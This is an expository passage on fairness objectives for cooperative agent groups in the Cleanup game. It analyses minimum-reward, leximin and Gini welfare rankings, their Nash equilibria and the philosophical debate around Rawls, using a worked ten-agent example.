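# When everyone cleans and nobody eats: collapsed division of labour in cooperative agent groups and the role of minimum-reward objectives

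## The Cleanup game and the ways a group can divide its work

Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, reported a run of the computer game Cleanup in which ten agents followed a program tuned to raise the reward of the worst-off agent. All ten cleaned the river, and none ate the apples that grow when the river is clean. Every agent ended with a loss, and because the losses were about the same size, the group got a perfect score on the usual measure of equality.

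A result like this can arise because the program's objective ranks a bad outcome too high, or because the process that writes or trains the program never reaches the outcome the objective ranks highest. Separately, a measure such as equality can make a failed group look successful, so nobody corrects the failure. Telling these problems apart requires knowing how the game works and what a good division of labour in it would look like.

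### Agents, rewards and social dilemmas

An agent in Cleanup is a figure on a grid that takes one action per time step, such as moving a cell, turning or firing a beam. Its policy is the rule that determines its action in each situation. Researchers mainly produce policies by training a neural network through trial and error (reinforcement learning) or by having a language model write the policy as computer code. After each step, every agent receives a reward, a number that can be positive, zero or negative. One play of the game is an episode, typically 1,000 steps long, and an agent's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode.

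Most research with Cleanup concerns social dilemmas, situations in which each agent does better by leaving some necessary work to the others, but all of them do badly if nobody does the work. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, introduced the game and gave a definition that fits games lasting many steps. They sort policies into cooperating and defecting ones and set three conditions:

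- A group in which everyone cooperates earns more per agent than a group in which everyone defects.
- An agent earns more when everyone cooperates than when it cooperates and the others exploit it.
- Defection is tempting, out of fear or greed or both. Fear applies when few agents cooperate and a defector still earns more than a cooperator. Greed applies when many cooperate and a defector earns more by exploiting them.

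To check that Cleanup meets these conditions, Hughes and colleagues trained groups in which some agents could not clean and the rest received a small reward for the group's success. They then plotted a Schelling diagram, which shows what one further agent would earn by cooperating or defecting for each number of other cooperators. The curves confirmed that Cleanup is a public goods dilemma, in which a few agents give up reward to provide something everyone can use.

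### The rules of Cleanup

*Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026) uses a stripped-down version of Cleanup in which four language-model agents each choose, every round, to harvest or to clean. The harvesters split that round's apples evenly, and the cleaners get nothing. If too few agents clean, pollution builds up and the supply of apples falls to zero, where it stays until enough cleaning brings the pollution back down.

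The full game adds space and time. The map has a river on one side and an orchard on the other. An agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. Waste gathers in the river, and the more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. In the 2018 version, new waste appears with probability 0.5 on each step until it covers 40 per cent of the river, at which point no apples grow. The episode begins with the river just past this limit, so agents have to clean some of the waste before any apples can grow.

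Agents clean by firing a beam that removes waste only a short distance in front of them. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a collection of test games that includes a seven-player Cleanup, explains that a cleaner therefore has to leave the orchard. Agents can also fire a penalty beam at each other. In the 2018 game, this subtracts 1 from the shooter's reward and 50 from the target's. In *Melting Pot 2.0*, a hit instead takes the target out of play for 50 steps.

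The effect of cleaning on an agent's reward depends on the version of the game. In the 2018 version, only apples and penalty beams directly change an agent's reward. As Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019) write in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, cleaning "provides no reward but is necessary to generate any apples". An agent that is cleaning at the river also cannot pick apples. In the 2026 version, which Gallego built for policies written as code, each shot of the cleaning beam also subtracts 1 from the agent's reward. This version, described in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026), has ten agents on a large map, nine possible actions, a cleaning beam five cells long and three wide, and a penalty beam that takes 50 from the target's reward and removes the target for 25 steps.

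When cleaning carries no penalty, a group in which everyone cleans ends with a reward of 0 for each agent, the same as a group in which nobody cleans. When each cleaning shot subtracts 1 from the agent's reward, a group in which everyone cleans ends below zero, which is worse than if every agent had stood still for the whole episode.

The code version also puts one program in charge of all the agents. The neural-network agents of Hughes and colleagues each learned their own policy and saw only a small window of the map around them. In Gallego's experiments, one program runs all ten agents and can read the entire state of the game. It receives each agent's number as an input, so it can send agent 3 to the river and agent 7 to the orchard. No agent can choose for itself to leave the work to others, so Gallego treats the task as a scheduling problem. Shared code can still produce something that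 looks like free-riding if it has every agent pursue its own short-term gain, as the programs from his unimproved starting set-up did.

### Two objectives for a group, and what selfish agents do instead

Whoever designs such a group has to decide what counts as doing well. Write R₁, R₂, … R_N for the returns of N agents in an episode of T steps. The efficiency objective is to make

U = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / T

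as large as possible. It is the group's total reward per step, and economists call an aim of this kind utilitarian. Moving ten points from one agent to another leaves U unchanged.

The minimum-reward objective is to make

min(R₁, R₂, … R_N)

as large as possible, where the minimum is simply the lowest return in the group. Other names for it are maximin and Rawlsian welfare, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that a just society should do as well as it can by its worst-off members. A gain for any agent other than the lowest leaves this number unchanged.

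Both are aims for the group as a whole. When each agent pursues its own return, the relevant concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one for each agent, in which no agent could raise its own return by changing its policy alone. An equilibrium can be very bad for every agent, because the definition only rules out gains that an agent could make by acting alone.

### The ten-agent example

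A small arithmetic model with 10 agents and 1,000 steps illustrates these ideas. A cleaner loses 0.2 reward a step on average, because it fires the beam on about one step in five and spends the others walking and turning. Apples grow at a rate of 4 a step if at least three agents are cleaning, and otherwise don't grow. An eater can pick at most 0.6 apples a step, since it also has to walk.

Consider four ways to organise the group.

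If nobody cleans, no apples grow and every agent ends with 0.

With three fixed cleaners, each cleaner loses 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. The other seven share 4 apples a step, or about 0.571 each, which is within what an eater can pick, so each ends with about 571.

Under rotation, agents take turns cleaning, three at a time, so each cleans for 300 steps and eats for 700. Each agent loses 60 reward while cleaning and picks 400 apples while eating, for a return of 340.

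If everyone cleans, the river is spotless, the orchard fills up and nobody picks anything. Each agent loses 200.

| Arrangement | Return of each agent | Total | U | Lowest return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three fixed cleaners | −200 for three, about 571 for seven | 3,400 | 3.4 | −200 |
| Rotation | 340 | 3,400 | 3.4 | 340 |
| Everyone cleans | −200 | −2,000 | −2.0 | −200 |

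The efficiency objective ranks fixed cleaners and rotation tied for first and all-cleaning last. The minimum-reward objective ranks rotation first, nobody-cleans second, and fixed cleaners and all-cleaning tied for last, even though the group with fixed cleaners produces 3,400 points of reward and the all-cleaning group loses 2,000.

Selfish agents would settle on none of the productive arrangements. Nobody cleaning is a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that cleans the river alone gets no apples and its reward falls from 0 to −200. The other three arrangements are not equilibria, because in each of them an agent gains by cleaning less. A fixed cleaner that stops working raises its reward from −200 to 0, even though this ruins the harvest for the seven eaters. An agent that skips its turns in the rotation, while the others keep to the timetable, avoids a penalty of 60 for using the beam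 and ends with 400. When everyone cleans, an agent that leaves for the orchard collects 600, because the other nine are still tending the river.

The example also shows that "cooperation" in this game can't mean cleaning all the time. Ten full-time cleaners earn less than ten idlers, which would violate the first condition for a social dilemma. A cooperating policy must therefore include eating. Rotation meets the condition because each agent earns 340, compared with 0 when all ten idle.

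The model is crude because it gives apple growth a sharp step at three cleaners, whereas growth in the real game declines gradually as waste accumulates. It also leaves out the penalty beam, the dirty river at the start and the time it takes to swap roles. Its numbers are still close to those Gallego measured. When his system used the stronger of two language models and aimed for efficiency, it produced programs that relied on fixed cleaners, with the worst-off agent at about −200 and U at about 3.2. When it aimed for the minimum reward, the programs rotated the duty, with the worst-off agent at about 290 and U almost unchanged.

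### How the division of work goes wrong

A group can fail by earning much less total reward than it could, or by sharing reward unequally. One failure often occurs without the other, and it helps to sort the failures by how much cleaning gets done and who does it.

Too little cleaning is the failure the game's inventors had in mind. If nobody cleans, the outcome is wasteful but perfectly equal. If only one or two agents clean in the ten-agent example, the outcome is also unequal, because each cleaner loses 200 while the river stays too dirty to help anyone.

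Teams of recent language models still drift towards having fewer cleaners. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put teams of five identical agents into a variant of Cleanup with hidden rules about which tools remove which waste, and let each team play the same map for five trials. They tracked the "effective number of cleaners", which is 5 when all five agents clear equal amounts of waste and 1 when a single agent clears all of it. The number fell from trial to trial for seven of the eight models tested. Teams of GPT-6-Sol, GPT-6-Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also cleaned less in total and earned less. One agent wrote in its notes, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemma 4 31B kept both their cleaning and their returns high even as the work became more concentrated, so concentration alone did not ruin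 a team. Each model played only three episodes, so the results support the general drift better than any ranking of the models.

A permanent split between cleaners and eaters is unequal, but it need not waste anything. In the ten-agent example, three fixed cleaners produce the same total as rotation. Trained agents can also find productive splits. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five to dislike being ahead of others, and in some of these groups two agents consistently cleared large amounts of waste and the total return was high. Guo and colleagues saw a lopsided split when five different models shared one game. Claude Opus 5.5 took on a growing share of the cleaning, and its return fell far below what it earned in an all-Claude team. The mixed team still collected more apples than every single-model team except Claude's, with the largest gains going to the models that cleaned least.

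A split can be wasteful as well as unequal, though. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, trained pairs of neural-network agents on Cleanup, with ten runs for each method. All ten runs ended with one cleaner and one free rider when each agent learned from its own reward, and also when both learned from the group's average reward, which is equivalent to the efficiency objective. In a setting where half of all cleaning shots failed, these pairs earned a total of 0.12 and 0.18 per step, respectively. Pairs trained on a mixture of concern for the other agent and concern for fairness earned 0.31, and both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. The pairs trained on the group's reward cleaned almost as much as these pairs but earned much less. A higher total would have scored better on their own objective, so the fault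 lies with the learning process rather than the objective. The result may not carry over to groups of ten, because a permanent cleaner in a pair leaves only half the group to collect apples, while three cleaners in a group of ten leave seven agents to do so.

Too much cleaning has received less attention than the other failures. In the ten-agent example, a fourth permanent cleaner lowers the total reward from 3,400 to 2,800, because that cleaner loses 200 firing its beam and the six remaining eaters can no longer pick everything that grows. A fifth lowers it to 2,000. These groups are wasteful and unequal, with each cleaner at −200 and each eater at 600. Gallego points out in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* that under-cleaning and over-cleaning can yield the same total reward but need opposite corrections. In the example, two cleaners and eight cleaners both give a total of −400.

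The all-cleaning collapse is the most wasteful arrangement in the table and, like the group in which nobody cleans, perfectly equal. It is a collapse because the cleaning never stops. The trained groups of Eccles and colleagues, by contrast, solved the dilemma partly by cleaning together for a while. One agent periodically led several others to the river to clean, and then they ate.

Every agent can end up cleaning and none eating even without a minimum-reward objective. When Gallego tried Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller language model, with instructions that asked only for high reward per agent, its starting program had the agents fire the cleaning beam repeatedly without collecting apples. Each agent finished at −1,000, the loss from firing once on every step of the episode.

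## Theory: what a minimum-reward objective ranks and what it ignores

In the ten-agent example, the minimum-reward objective ranks rotation first, with a lowest return of 340. An all-cleaning group picks no apples, so none of its agents can end above 0, and any timetable that gives all ten agents a positive return has a higher minimum. Whatever the exact returns, all-cleaning is never the best outcome under the designer's objective as long as every agent can take turns.

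The objective does much worse at comparing the outcomes that fall short of rotation.

### Ties at the bottom of the ranking

Suppose each agent either always cleans or never does, and the number of cleaners varies from one to ten. The lowest return is always −200, because every group has at least one full-time cleaner, while the total return ranges from −2,000 to 3,400. The minimum-reward objective gives all these groups the same score and ranks them below ten agents that do nothing.

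Removing the penalty for cleaning, as in the 2018 version of the game, adds another tie. Rotation now earns each agent 400. A group with fixed cleaners, an idle group and an all-cleaning group all have a lowest return of 0, although the first collects 4,000 apples and the other two collect none.

These ties matter most when agents can't rotate roles. If each agent must keep one role for the whole episode and cleaning carries no reward penalty, the highest possible minimum reward is 0. The all-cleaning collapse also gives a minimum of 0, so it ties for the top rank. If cleaning is penalised, the top-ranked outcome under fixed roles is for nobody to clean.

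A single agent that nobody can help has a similar effect. Suppose agent 10 is stuck behind a wall and earns 0 whatever the others do. The other nine could share the cleaning and earn about 333 each, but the lowest return would still be 0, so the objective scores this no higher than all nine staying idle. If cleaning carries no reward penalty, the score is also the same when all nine clean full-time.

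Neither condition held in the run described at the start of the first section. Agents gave up reward to clean in that game, and the program could tell them apart and make them take turns. The objective ranked the collapse near the bottom, so the search for a program must be part of the explanation (see the next section).

### Weak and strong Pareto efficiency

In economics, one outcome Pareto-dominates another if every agent does at least as well in it and at least one does better. An outcome is strongly Pareto efficient if no achievable outcome dominates it. It is weakly Pareto efficient if no achievable outcome makes every agent strictly better off. Weak efficiency is much easier to satisfy.

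Any outcome with the highest possible minimum return is weakly efficient, meaning that no other possible outcome gives every agent a strictly higher return. If one did, its minimum return would be higher too.

An outcome that maximizes the minimum reward can still fail to be strongly efficient. In the version with free cleaning and fixed roles, everyone cleaning is an optimum, with a minimum reward of 0. Sending seven of the ten agents to the orchard raises each of them to 571 and leaves the other three at 0. The collapse is not strongly efficient, because seven agents can gain without anyone losing, but the minimum is 0 in both cases, so the objective ranks them equally.

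Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, list monotonicity as the most basic requirement on a measure of group welfare. It means that if one agent gains and nobody loses, the score should rise. The plain minimum does not meet this requirement, because it stays the same unless the agent that gains is the only one with the lowest reward.

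*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) and *Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Fairness Guarantees using Lorenz Dominance* (Michailidis, Röpke and colleagues, 2026) both warn that maximising the minimum often gives inefficient results. The warning covers two different problems. Maximising the minimum may waste reward when several policies tie on the minimum, which a better tie-breaking rule can fix without lowering that minimum. It may also give up a lot of total reward for a small increase in the minimum, which follows from putting the worst-off first.

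### Leximin

Leximin breaks ties between outcomes with the same minimum return. It sorts each outcome's returns from lowest to highest, then ranks higher the outcome with the larger return at the first position where the two lists differ.

In the ten-agent example with costly cleaning, the all-cleaning group has −200 at all ten places. The group with fixed cleaners also has −200 at the first three places but has 571 from the fourth on, so it ranks higher. The full ranking, from best to worst, is rotation, nobody cleans, fixed cleaners, everyone cleans.

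A leximin optimum is strongly efficient. If another outcome dominated it, that outcome's sorted list of rewards would be at least as high at every place and higher somewhere, so leximin would have ranked it higher. The leximin optimum also has the highest possible minimum, so its lowest reward is the same as under an objective that maximizes only the minimum.

Like the plain minimum, leximin gives absolute priority to the lowest value. *Leximin Approximation* (Hartman, Hassidim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three options whose sorted values are (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). Leximin ranks the third option first because a gain of 1 for the worst-off person outweighs losses of 20 and 30 for the others, compared with the second option.

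Leximin is also awkward to use as a training target. Most learning methods need a single number to maximize, and Hartman and colleagues note that no single formula reproduces the leximin order in all problems. A common method works in rounds. It finds the highest value that all agents can reach together, fixes the values of the agents that can't go any higher, and repeats with the rest. Small errors can break this method. If two people divide one unit and the solver returns 0.49 each instead of 0.5, either could still reach 0.51, so the method fixes neither and may never stop.

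Noise causes a related problem in a game like Cleanup, because measured returns almost never tie exactly. A difference between −200.3 and −199.8 at the lowest place would settle the comparison before leximin reached the seven eaters' returns. Hartman and colleagues add a tolerance, so a difference at some place counts only if it is large enough and the preferred outcome does at least as well at every place below. With a tolerance of 1 in their example, the second and third options both beat the first, and neither beats the other.

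### Other repaired objectives

Other repairs give a single number, which makes them easier to optimise. The simplest adds a little of the average to the minimum:

min(R₁, …, R_N) + ε × (R₁ + … + R_N) / N

where ε is a small positive weight. Any agent's gain now raises the score, so every optimum is strongly efficient. The price is that the worst-off agent loses its absolute priority. With ε = 0.1, the rule accepts a loss of 1 point at the bottom in return for a gain of more than 10 points in the average. Zhang and Shah (2014), in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision-Making*, proposed a criterion of this type, which maximises the worst agent's performance while taking some account of the group's.

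Generalised Gini welfare gives every place in the sorted list a weight. Write R₍₁₎ ≤ R₍₂₎ ≤ … ≤ R₍N₎ for the returns from lowest to highest. The score is

w₁R₍₁₎ + w₂R₍₂₎ + … + w_N R₍N₎

with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_N > 0 and weights that add up to 1. Because the weights are positive, every gain counts. Because they decrease, moving ten points from an eater to a cleaner raises the score as long as the cleaner stays behind the eater. Putting all the weight on the first place would give back the plain minimum, and equal weights would give the average.

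The table applies these rules to the example with costly cleaning. The Gini weights are proportional to 10, 9, 8 and so on down to 1.

| Arrangement | Minimum | Minimum plus 0.1 × average | Gini welfare | Leximin rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 340 | 374 | 340 | 1 |
| Nobody cleans | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Three fixed cleaners | −200 | −166 | 193 | 3 |
| Everyone cleans | −200 | −220 | −200 | 4 |

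All three repairs rank rotation first and everyone cleaning last, but they differ on whether the group with fixed cleaners, which is productive but has three losers, ranks above an idle group with none. Gini welfare ranks the fixed-cleaner group higher as long as the three lowest places carry less than about 74 per cent of the weight. If each weight is half the one before, those places carry 88 per cent, the fixed-cleaner group scores −104, and the idle group ranks higher. With the minimum plus a share ε of the average, the fixed-cleaner group ranks higher only if ε exceeds 0.59.

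Michailidis and colleagues use Lorenz dominance, which doesn't require choosing weights. It compares the lowest return, then the sum of the lowest two, then the sum of the lowest three, up to the total. One outcome dominates another if it is at least as high on all these sums and higher on at least one. Rotation dominates the other three arrangements, and all the others dominate everyone cleaning. Neither fixed cleaners nor idleness dominates the other, since the idle group has the higher lowest return and the group with fixed cleaners has the higher total. I think this is right, because only that comparison needs a value judgement.

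Proportional fairness, also known as Nash welfare, maximises the sum of the logarithms of the returns:

log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log R_N

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the agents' rewards, which is the same as maximising their product. A logarithm grows quickly at low values and slowly at high ones, so an extra point of reward raises the objective more when it goes to an agent that has little. *Equitable Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (Killian, Jain and colleagues, 2023) compares proportional fairness with maximising the total and maximising the minimum on a small problem in which a planner divides two units of a resource between two groups. Maximising the total gives the groups rewards of 1 and 12, maximising the minimum gives them 5 and 4, and proportional fairness gives them 3 and 8.

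A score based on the logarithms of returns doesn't work in Cleanup when cleaning has a cost, because a negative number has no real logarithm and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. Of the four arrangements, only rotation gets a finite score. Multiplying the returns instead is worse. Ten returns of −200 have a positive product, since the minus signs cancel, so the all-cleaning group ranks second, ahead of the idle group. If each agent loses 1,000, as in Gallego's trial with Gemma 4 26B, the product exceeds that of rotation. A designer could make every return positive by adding a constant, but the choice of constant affects the ranking. Adding 201 ranks idleness above fixed cleaners, while adding 1,000 reverses that order.

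### The period over which the minimum is taken

All the scores so far use returns for the whole episode. A designer could instead add up the lowest reward at each time step. The two results can differ greatly because the agent with the lowest reward may change from step to step.

At average rates, an agent loses 0.2 on each step it spends cleaning. When agents rotate cleaning duty, three of them are cleaning at any time, so the lowest rate is −0.2 at every step and the per-step score for the episode is −200. A group with fixed cleaners and a group in which everyone cleans get the same score. The per-step minimum therefore does not reward rotation for spreading the work, and it ranks an idle group above all three.

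The per-step score favours groups whose agents all do the same thing at the same time. Suppose all ten agents clean for 600 steps while apples pile up in the orchard, and then all ten eat for 400. If the orchard can hold 2,400 apples, each agent picks 240 and loses 120 cleaning, for a return of 120. No agent is ever behind another, so the per-step score is also 120, compared with −200 for rotation. The whole-episode minimum reverses this ranking, with 340 for rotation and 120 for the synchronised group. The synchronised group's total return is also lower, at 1,200 compared with 3,400 for rotation.

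Synchronised work can do better in the real game, where apples keep growing for a while after cleaning stops. Gallego optimised the minimum in four Cleanup runs. In one of them, the instructions to the program writer had all agents switch together between cleaning and eating, depending on how much waste was in the river.

A minimum-reward objective, if read literally as a minimum over single steps, gives a designer very little information. If ten agents each independently pick an apple on six steps out of ten, all ten will pick one on the same step less than 1 per cent of the time. The lowest reward is therefore almost always 0 or −1, so a group can hardly score higher than it would by standing still.

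A window can also be longer than one step but shorter than an episode. Suppose each agent cleans for 30 steps and then eats for 70. In a window of 30 steps, some agent only cleans and ends with a total reward of −6. The worst-off agent's total reaches zero in a window of about 40 steps and 34, its full share, in a window of 100. If the turns are ten times as long, the windows must be ten times as long too.

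Fairness over a long period also requires a policy that can keep track of turns. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys dessert for a household whose members like different things. What it should buy this week depends on who got their favourite last week, so a rule based only on the present situation can't be fair over time. Their learning method keeps a running total of what each user has received, adds the future rewards expected from each action, and picks the action whose sum has the best welfare score. In Cleanup, a policy can keep track of turns using a clock and an agent number instead.

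### The minimum of expected returns and the expected minimum

Chance events in the game make returns vary between episodes, so a designer also has to decide whether to average before or after taking the minimum. The designer can either average each agent's return over many episodes and take the lowest average, or take the lowest return in each episode and average those.

Suppose the ten agents draw lots before each episode, and the three losers clean from beginning to end. Each agent has a 30 per cent chance of receiving −200 and a 70 per cent chance of receiving 571, so its expected return is 340. The minimum of the expected returns is therefore 340, the same as under rotation. The expected minimum is −200, because three agents receive −200 in every episode.

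The expected minimum can never be higher than the minimum of the expected returns. Fan and colleagues prefer to apply the objective to each episode's returns and then average, both for Nash welfare and for fair objectives in general, because averaging first can make a policy look fair when it is unfair in every episode. In their example, a policy tosses a coin and gives everything to one of two users. Averaging first ranks this policy slightly above one that always gives each user just under half.

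For Nash welfare, an efficient method can find the best policy when averaging comes first. Fan and colleagues prove that when averaging comes last, even getting arbitrarily close to the best policy is computationally intractable in general. Their proof turns the problem of allocating indivisible items among people into a game in which the agent hands out one item per step.

Gallego's experiments compute each agent's mean return over a set of test episodes with different random starting conditions, then take the lowest mean. A program that chose its permanent cleaners by their starting positions could therefore score well if the positions varied enough, even though each episode would leave some agents at a loss. Whether that would be a fault depends on whether the same agents play again. If the same ten agents play hundreds of episodes, their returns even out much as they would under rotation,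 but over a longer period.

### How much total reward fairness can cost

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis defined the price of fairness in 2011 as the share of the highest possible total that a group gives up by choosing a fair outcome. For max-min fairness, which in their work means leximin, they proved that the price for n agents is at most

1 − 4n / (n + 1)²

For ten agents this is 81/121, or about 67 per cent. For two agents it is 11 per cent, and for a hundred it is 96 per cent.

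The bound assumes that no agent's utility is negative and that any blend of two achievable outcomes is also achievable, for example by spending part of the time on each. It also assumes that every agent has the same maximum utility, meaning the most it could get if the planner cared only about that agent. *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* (2025) reports that the bound is tight under these conditions, so no smaller bound would hold in every case.

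An example with ten agents shows how the loss can get so large. Five of them can each receive 1 at once. Each of the other five can receive 1 only if everybody else gets nothing. Always serving the first five together gives the highest total, 5. Max-min fairness divides the time into six equal parts, one for the compatible five and one for each of the others. Every agent then gets one sixth, and the total falls to 1.67, a loss of 67 per cent.

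*Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* finds that, among agents with unequal maximum utilities, the price of fairness is highest when one agent could gain a great deal and all the others very little. The fair outcome in this setting equalises each agent's fraction of its own maximum utility as far as possible, instead of raw utility.

Cleanup is far from these worst cases because its agents are interchangeable. If swapping roles loses no reward, the agents can spend equal time in each role of the arrangement with the highest total, which leaves the total unchanged and gives each agent an equal share. No arrangement can give its worst-off agent more, because the lowest return can't exceed the average. The price of fairness is therefore zero, as in the ten-agent example. The 1 and 18 per cent efficiency losses that Gallego measured with two program writers must come from reward lost in swapping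 roles or from the difficulty of writing a good rotation.

### Rawls's case for the worst-off, and two objections

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their place in society. He argued that they would choose cautiously and, once equal basic liberties and fair opportunities were secure, allow inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged.

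Cousins (2023), in *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning*, recasts this as a game. One player designs a world, and an opponent then chooses which inhabitant the designer will become. The opponent will always choose the worst-off inhabitant, so the designer's best move is to make that person's position as good as possible.

Real life has no such opponent, so Rawls needed other reasons for playing safe. He gave three: people behind the veil have no basis for estimating probabilities, they care little about gains above what the safe choice guarantees, and riskier choices could leave them in a position they could hardly accept.

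The economist John Harsanyi attacked this reasoning in 1975. He pointed out that someone who always guarded against the worst case would turn down an excellent job in another city because the plane there might crash. He thought that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone, which leads them to maximise average utility. He also argued that the principle leads to bad moral choices. If two patients have pneumonia and there is medicine for only one, it favours treating a patient who is already dying of cancer over one who would recover fully if treated.

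Killian and colleagues give a numerical example of the same kind. One group gains enormously from each unit of a resource, while the other gains almost nothing but is always worse off than the first. Maximising the minimum gives every unit to the second group, regardless of how much the first group loses or how little the second gains.

Rawls replied that his principle applies to the main institutions of a society, which shape people's prospects over a whole life. He did not mean it as a rule for all decisions under risk, or for small-scale choices such as how a doctor should treat patients. This answers the examples of the plane and the medicine, but it also means that Rawls can't be cited in support of applying the principle to a team of ten programs in a game. Losing 200 points is not intolerable in the way a ruined life is, and a designer can estimate the probabilities by running the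 game many times.

In the ten-agent example, someone who had to join one of the groups without knowing their role would have an average return of 340 with fixed cleaners and 0 in the idle group. The minimum-reward objective ranks the idle group higher. Harsanyi's rule ranks the group with fixed cleaners higher, which looks more reasonable here, but it ranks fixed cleaners and rotation equally unless the utilities already reflect a dislike of risk. Cousins takes a middle course by restricting the opponent in the game. If the opponent has to leave part of the choice to chance, the designer's best strategy is to maximise a mixture of the minimum and the average, or some other form of generalised Gini welfare.

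The levelling-down objection, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous, is that if equality is good in itself, then making the better-off worse off is an improvement in one respect, even when it helps nobody. Going from three fixed cleaners to ten is levelling down, because the seven eaters each drop from 571 to −200 and the three cleaners gain nothing.

That change raises measured equality but leaves the minimum-reward objective unchanged, because the lowest return stays at −200. Parfit suggested giving priority to the worse-off without valuing equality for its own sake. On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and a change that benefits nobody has nothing in its favour. Leximin, generalised Gini welfare and the minimum plus a share of the average all penalise levelling down, because each ranks an outcome lower if any agent loses and none gains.

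Rawls knew about these ties and, following the economist Amartya Sen, described a version of his principle that works like leximin. He expected that it would seldom be needed, because he thought people's prospects in a society are so closely connected that large gains for the better-off would nearly always offer some way to help the worst-off too. In Cleanup, that connection exists only if the agents can trade places. With fixed roles, the eaters can gain 771 points each while the cleaners get none.

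## Theory: why a group in which everyone cleans can stay there

A designer who wants to raise the lowest return in a group can use that return as every agent's reward and let each agent learn its own policy. In the ten-agent example, when everyone cleans, each agent's return is −200. If agent 10 leaves for the orchard, its return rises to 600 and the group's total rises from −2,000 to −1,200. But the other nine agents still have −200 each, so agent 10's reward is still −200.

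Everyone cleaning is therefore a Nash equilibrium under a shared minimum. It is not an equilibrium when agents receive the group's total as their reward, because an agent that leaves adds 800 to the total. It is also not an equilibrium when each agent receives its own return, as the first section showed.

The table shows which of the four arrangements are equilibria under each kind of reward.

| Arrangement | Own return | Shared total | Shared minimum |
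|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cleans | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three fixed cleaners | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rotation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Everyone cleans | No | No | Yes |

If nobody cleans, an agent that starts cleaning alone ends with −200, which lowers the minimum from 0. If one of three fixed cleaners stops, the other two still have −200, so the minimum doesn't rise. Rotation gives the highest minimum the group can reach, so no change by one agent can raise it. Since all four arrangements are equilibria, a designer can't assume that a group that has settled has found a good one.

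The all-cleaning equilibrium is weak because agent 10 neither gains nor loses reward by leaving. Agents could drift away from the river one after another without any change in their reward. If only one full-time cleaner remained, that agent could raise the minimum from −200 to 0 by stopping. The group would then be idle, and an agent that started cleaning alone would lose reward.

The repaired objectives from the previous section break the tie. With the minimum plus 0.1 times the average, the first agent to leave raises everyone's reward from −220 to −212. Leximin also ranks the group higher once one agent has left.

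### How many agents must change at once

A second and then a third agent can follow agent 10 to the orchard, but the minimum reward stays at −200 as long as any agent cleans full-time, so it can't rise until all ten agents earn more than that.

The minimum rises only when every agent at the lowest return improves, so three fixed cleaners must change together. If they stop cleaning, the minimum rises to 0 and the harvest ends. To get above 0, they need help from two of the eaters. Five agents who take turns, three at a time, each clean for 600 steps and eat for 400, and end with about 109. The other five keep their 571. If only four shared the work, each would lose 150 by cleaning and pick about 143 apples, so the minimum would stay slightly below 0. Raising the minimum in an idle group also requires five agents to start sharing the work at once, provided that the other five pick the apples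 that grow.

Trial and error seldom produces changes like these. Suppose each agent independently has a 10 per cent chance of trying to clean less in any episode. All ten agents then try it in the same episode once in ten billion episodes. Even with a 50 per cent chance each, this happens only about once in a thousand episodes. If the agents share the total reward instead, one agent cleaning less is enough to raise it, and with a 10 per cent chance each, at least one agent tries this in about 65 per cent of episodes.

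Neural networks explore by varying single actions throughout an episode, so all ten agents may by chance fire the cleaning beam a little less than usual. The minimum reward then rises slightly, and whether an agent can learn from that depends on how clearly the rise is linked to its own actions.

### The learning signal under a minimum

Reinforcement learning makes actions more likely when higher reward follows them. Under a minimum-reward objective, the reward depends only on the return of the worst-off agent. *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, Ghosh and Shroff, 2023) builds this objective into a training method for a single controller that serves several agents. At each update, the method finds the agent with the lowest estimated return and uses only that agent's returns, so the other agents' gains and losses have no effect on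 the update.

When all ten agents clean, their returns are close together and chance determines which is lowest, so each agent has the lowest return in about one episode in ten. In the other nine, its reward depends on another agent's luck.

A rough calculation shows how weak the remaining signal is. Suppose the ten returns vary independently around −200 with a standard deviation of 10. The lowest of ten such returns is −215.4 on average, and the lowest of nine is −214.9. An agent that leaves for the orchard therefore raises the expected minimum by about half a point, while its own return rises by 800. To tell that half point from chance, a learner would need to average nearly 1,000 episodes with the agent at the river and as many with it in the orchard. The other nine agents would have to keep their policies fixed throughout, which they don't do if they are learning too.

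With noise, then, everyone cleaning is no longer an exact equilibrium for the expected minimum, but the gradient away from it is too small to be of much use. If the designer instead uses the minimum of the expected returns, that gradient is zero. Weak signals of this kind have prevented learning in practice. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) reports a task in which agents trained on the group's minimum learned no reasonable policy because the minimum stayed near 0.

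### The minimum-effort game

Economists have studied a similar problem with human players. In an experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, all at the same time and without talking. If e₁, …, e_n are the efforts chosen, player i earned

a × min(e₁, …, e_n) − b × e_i + c

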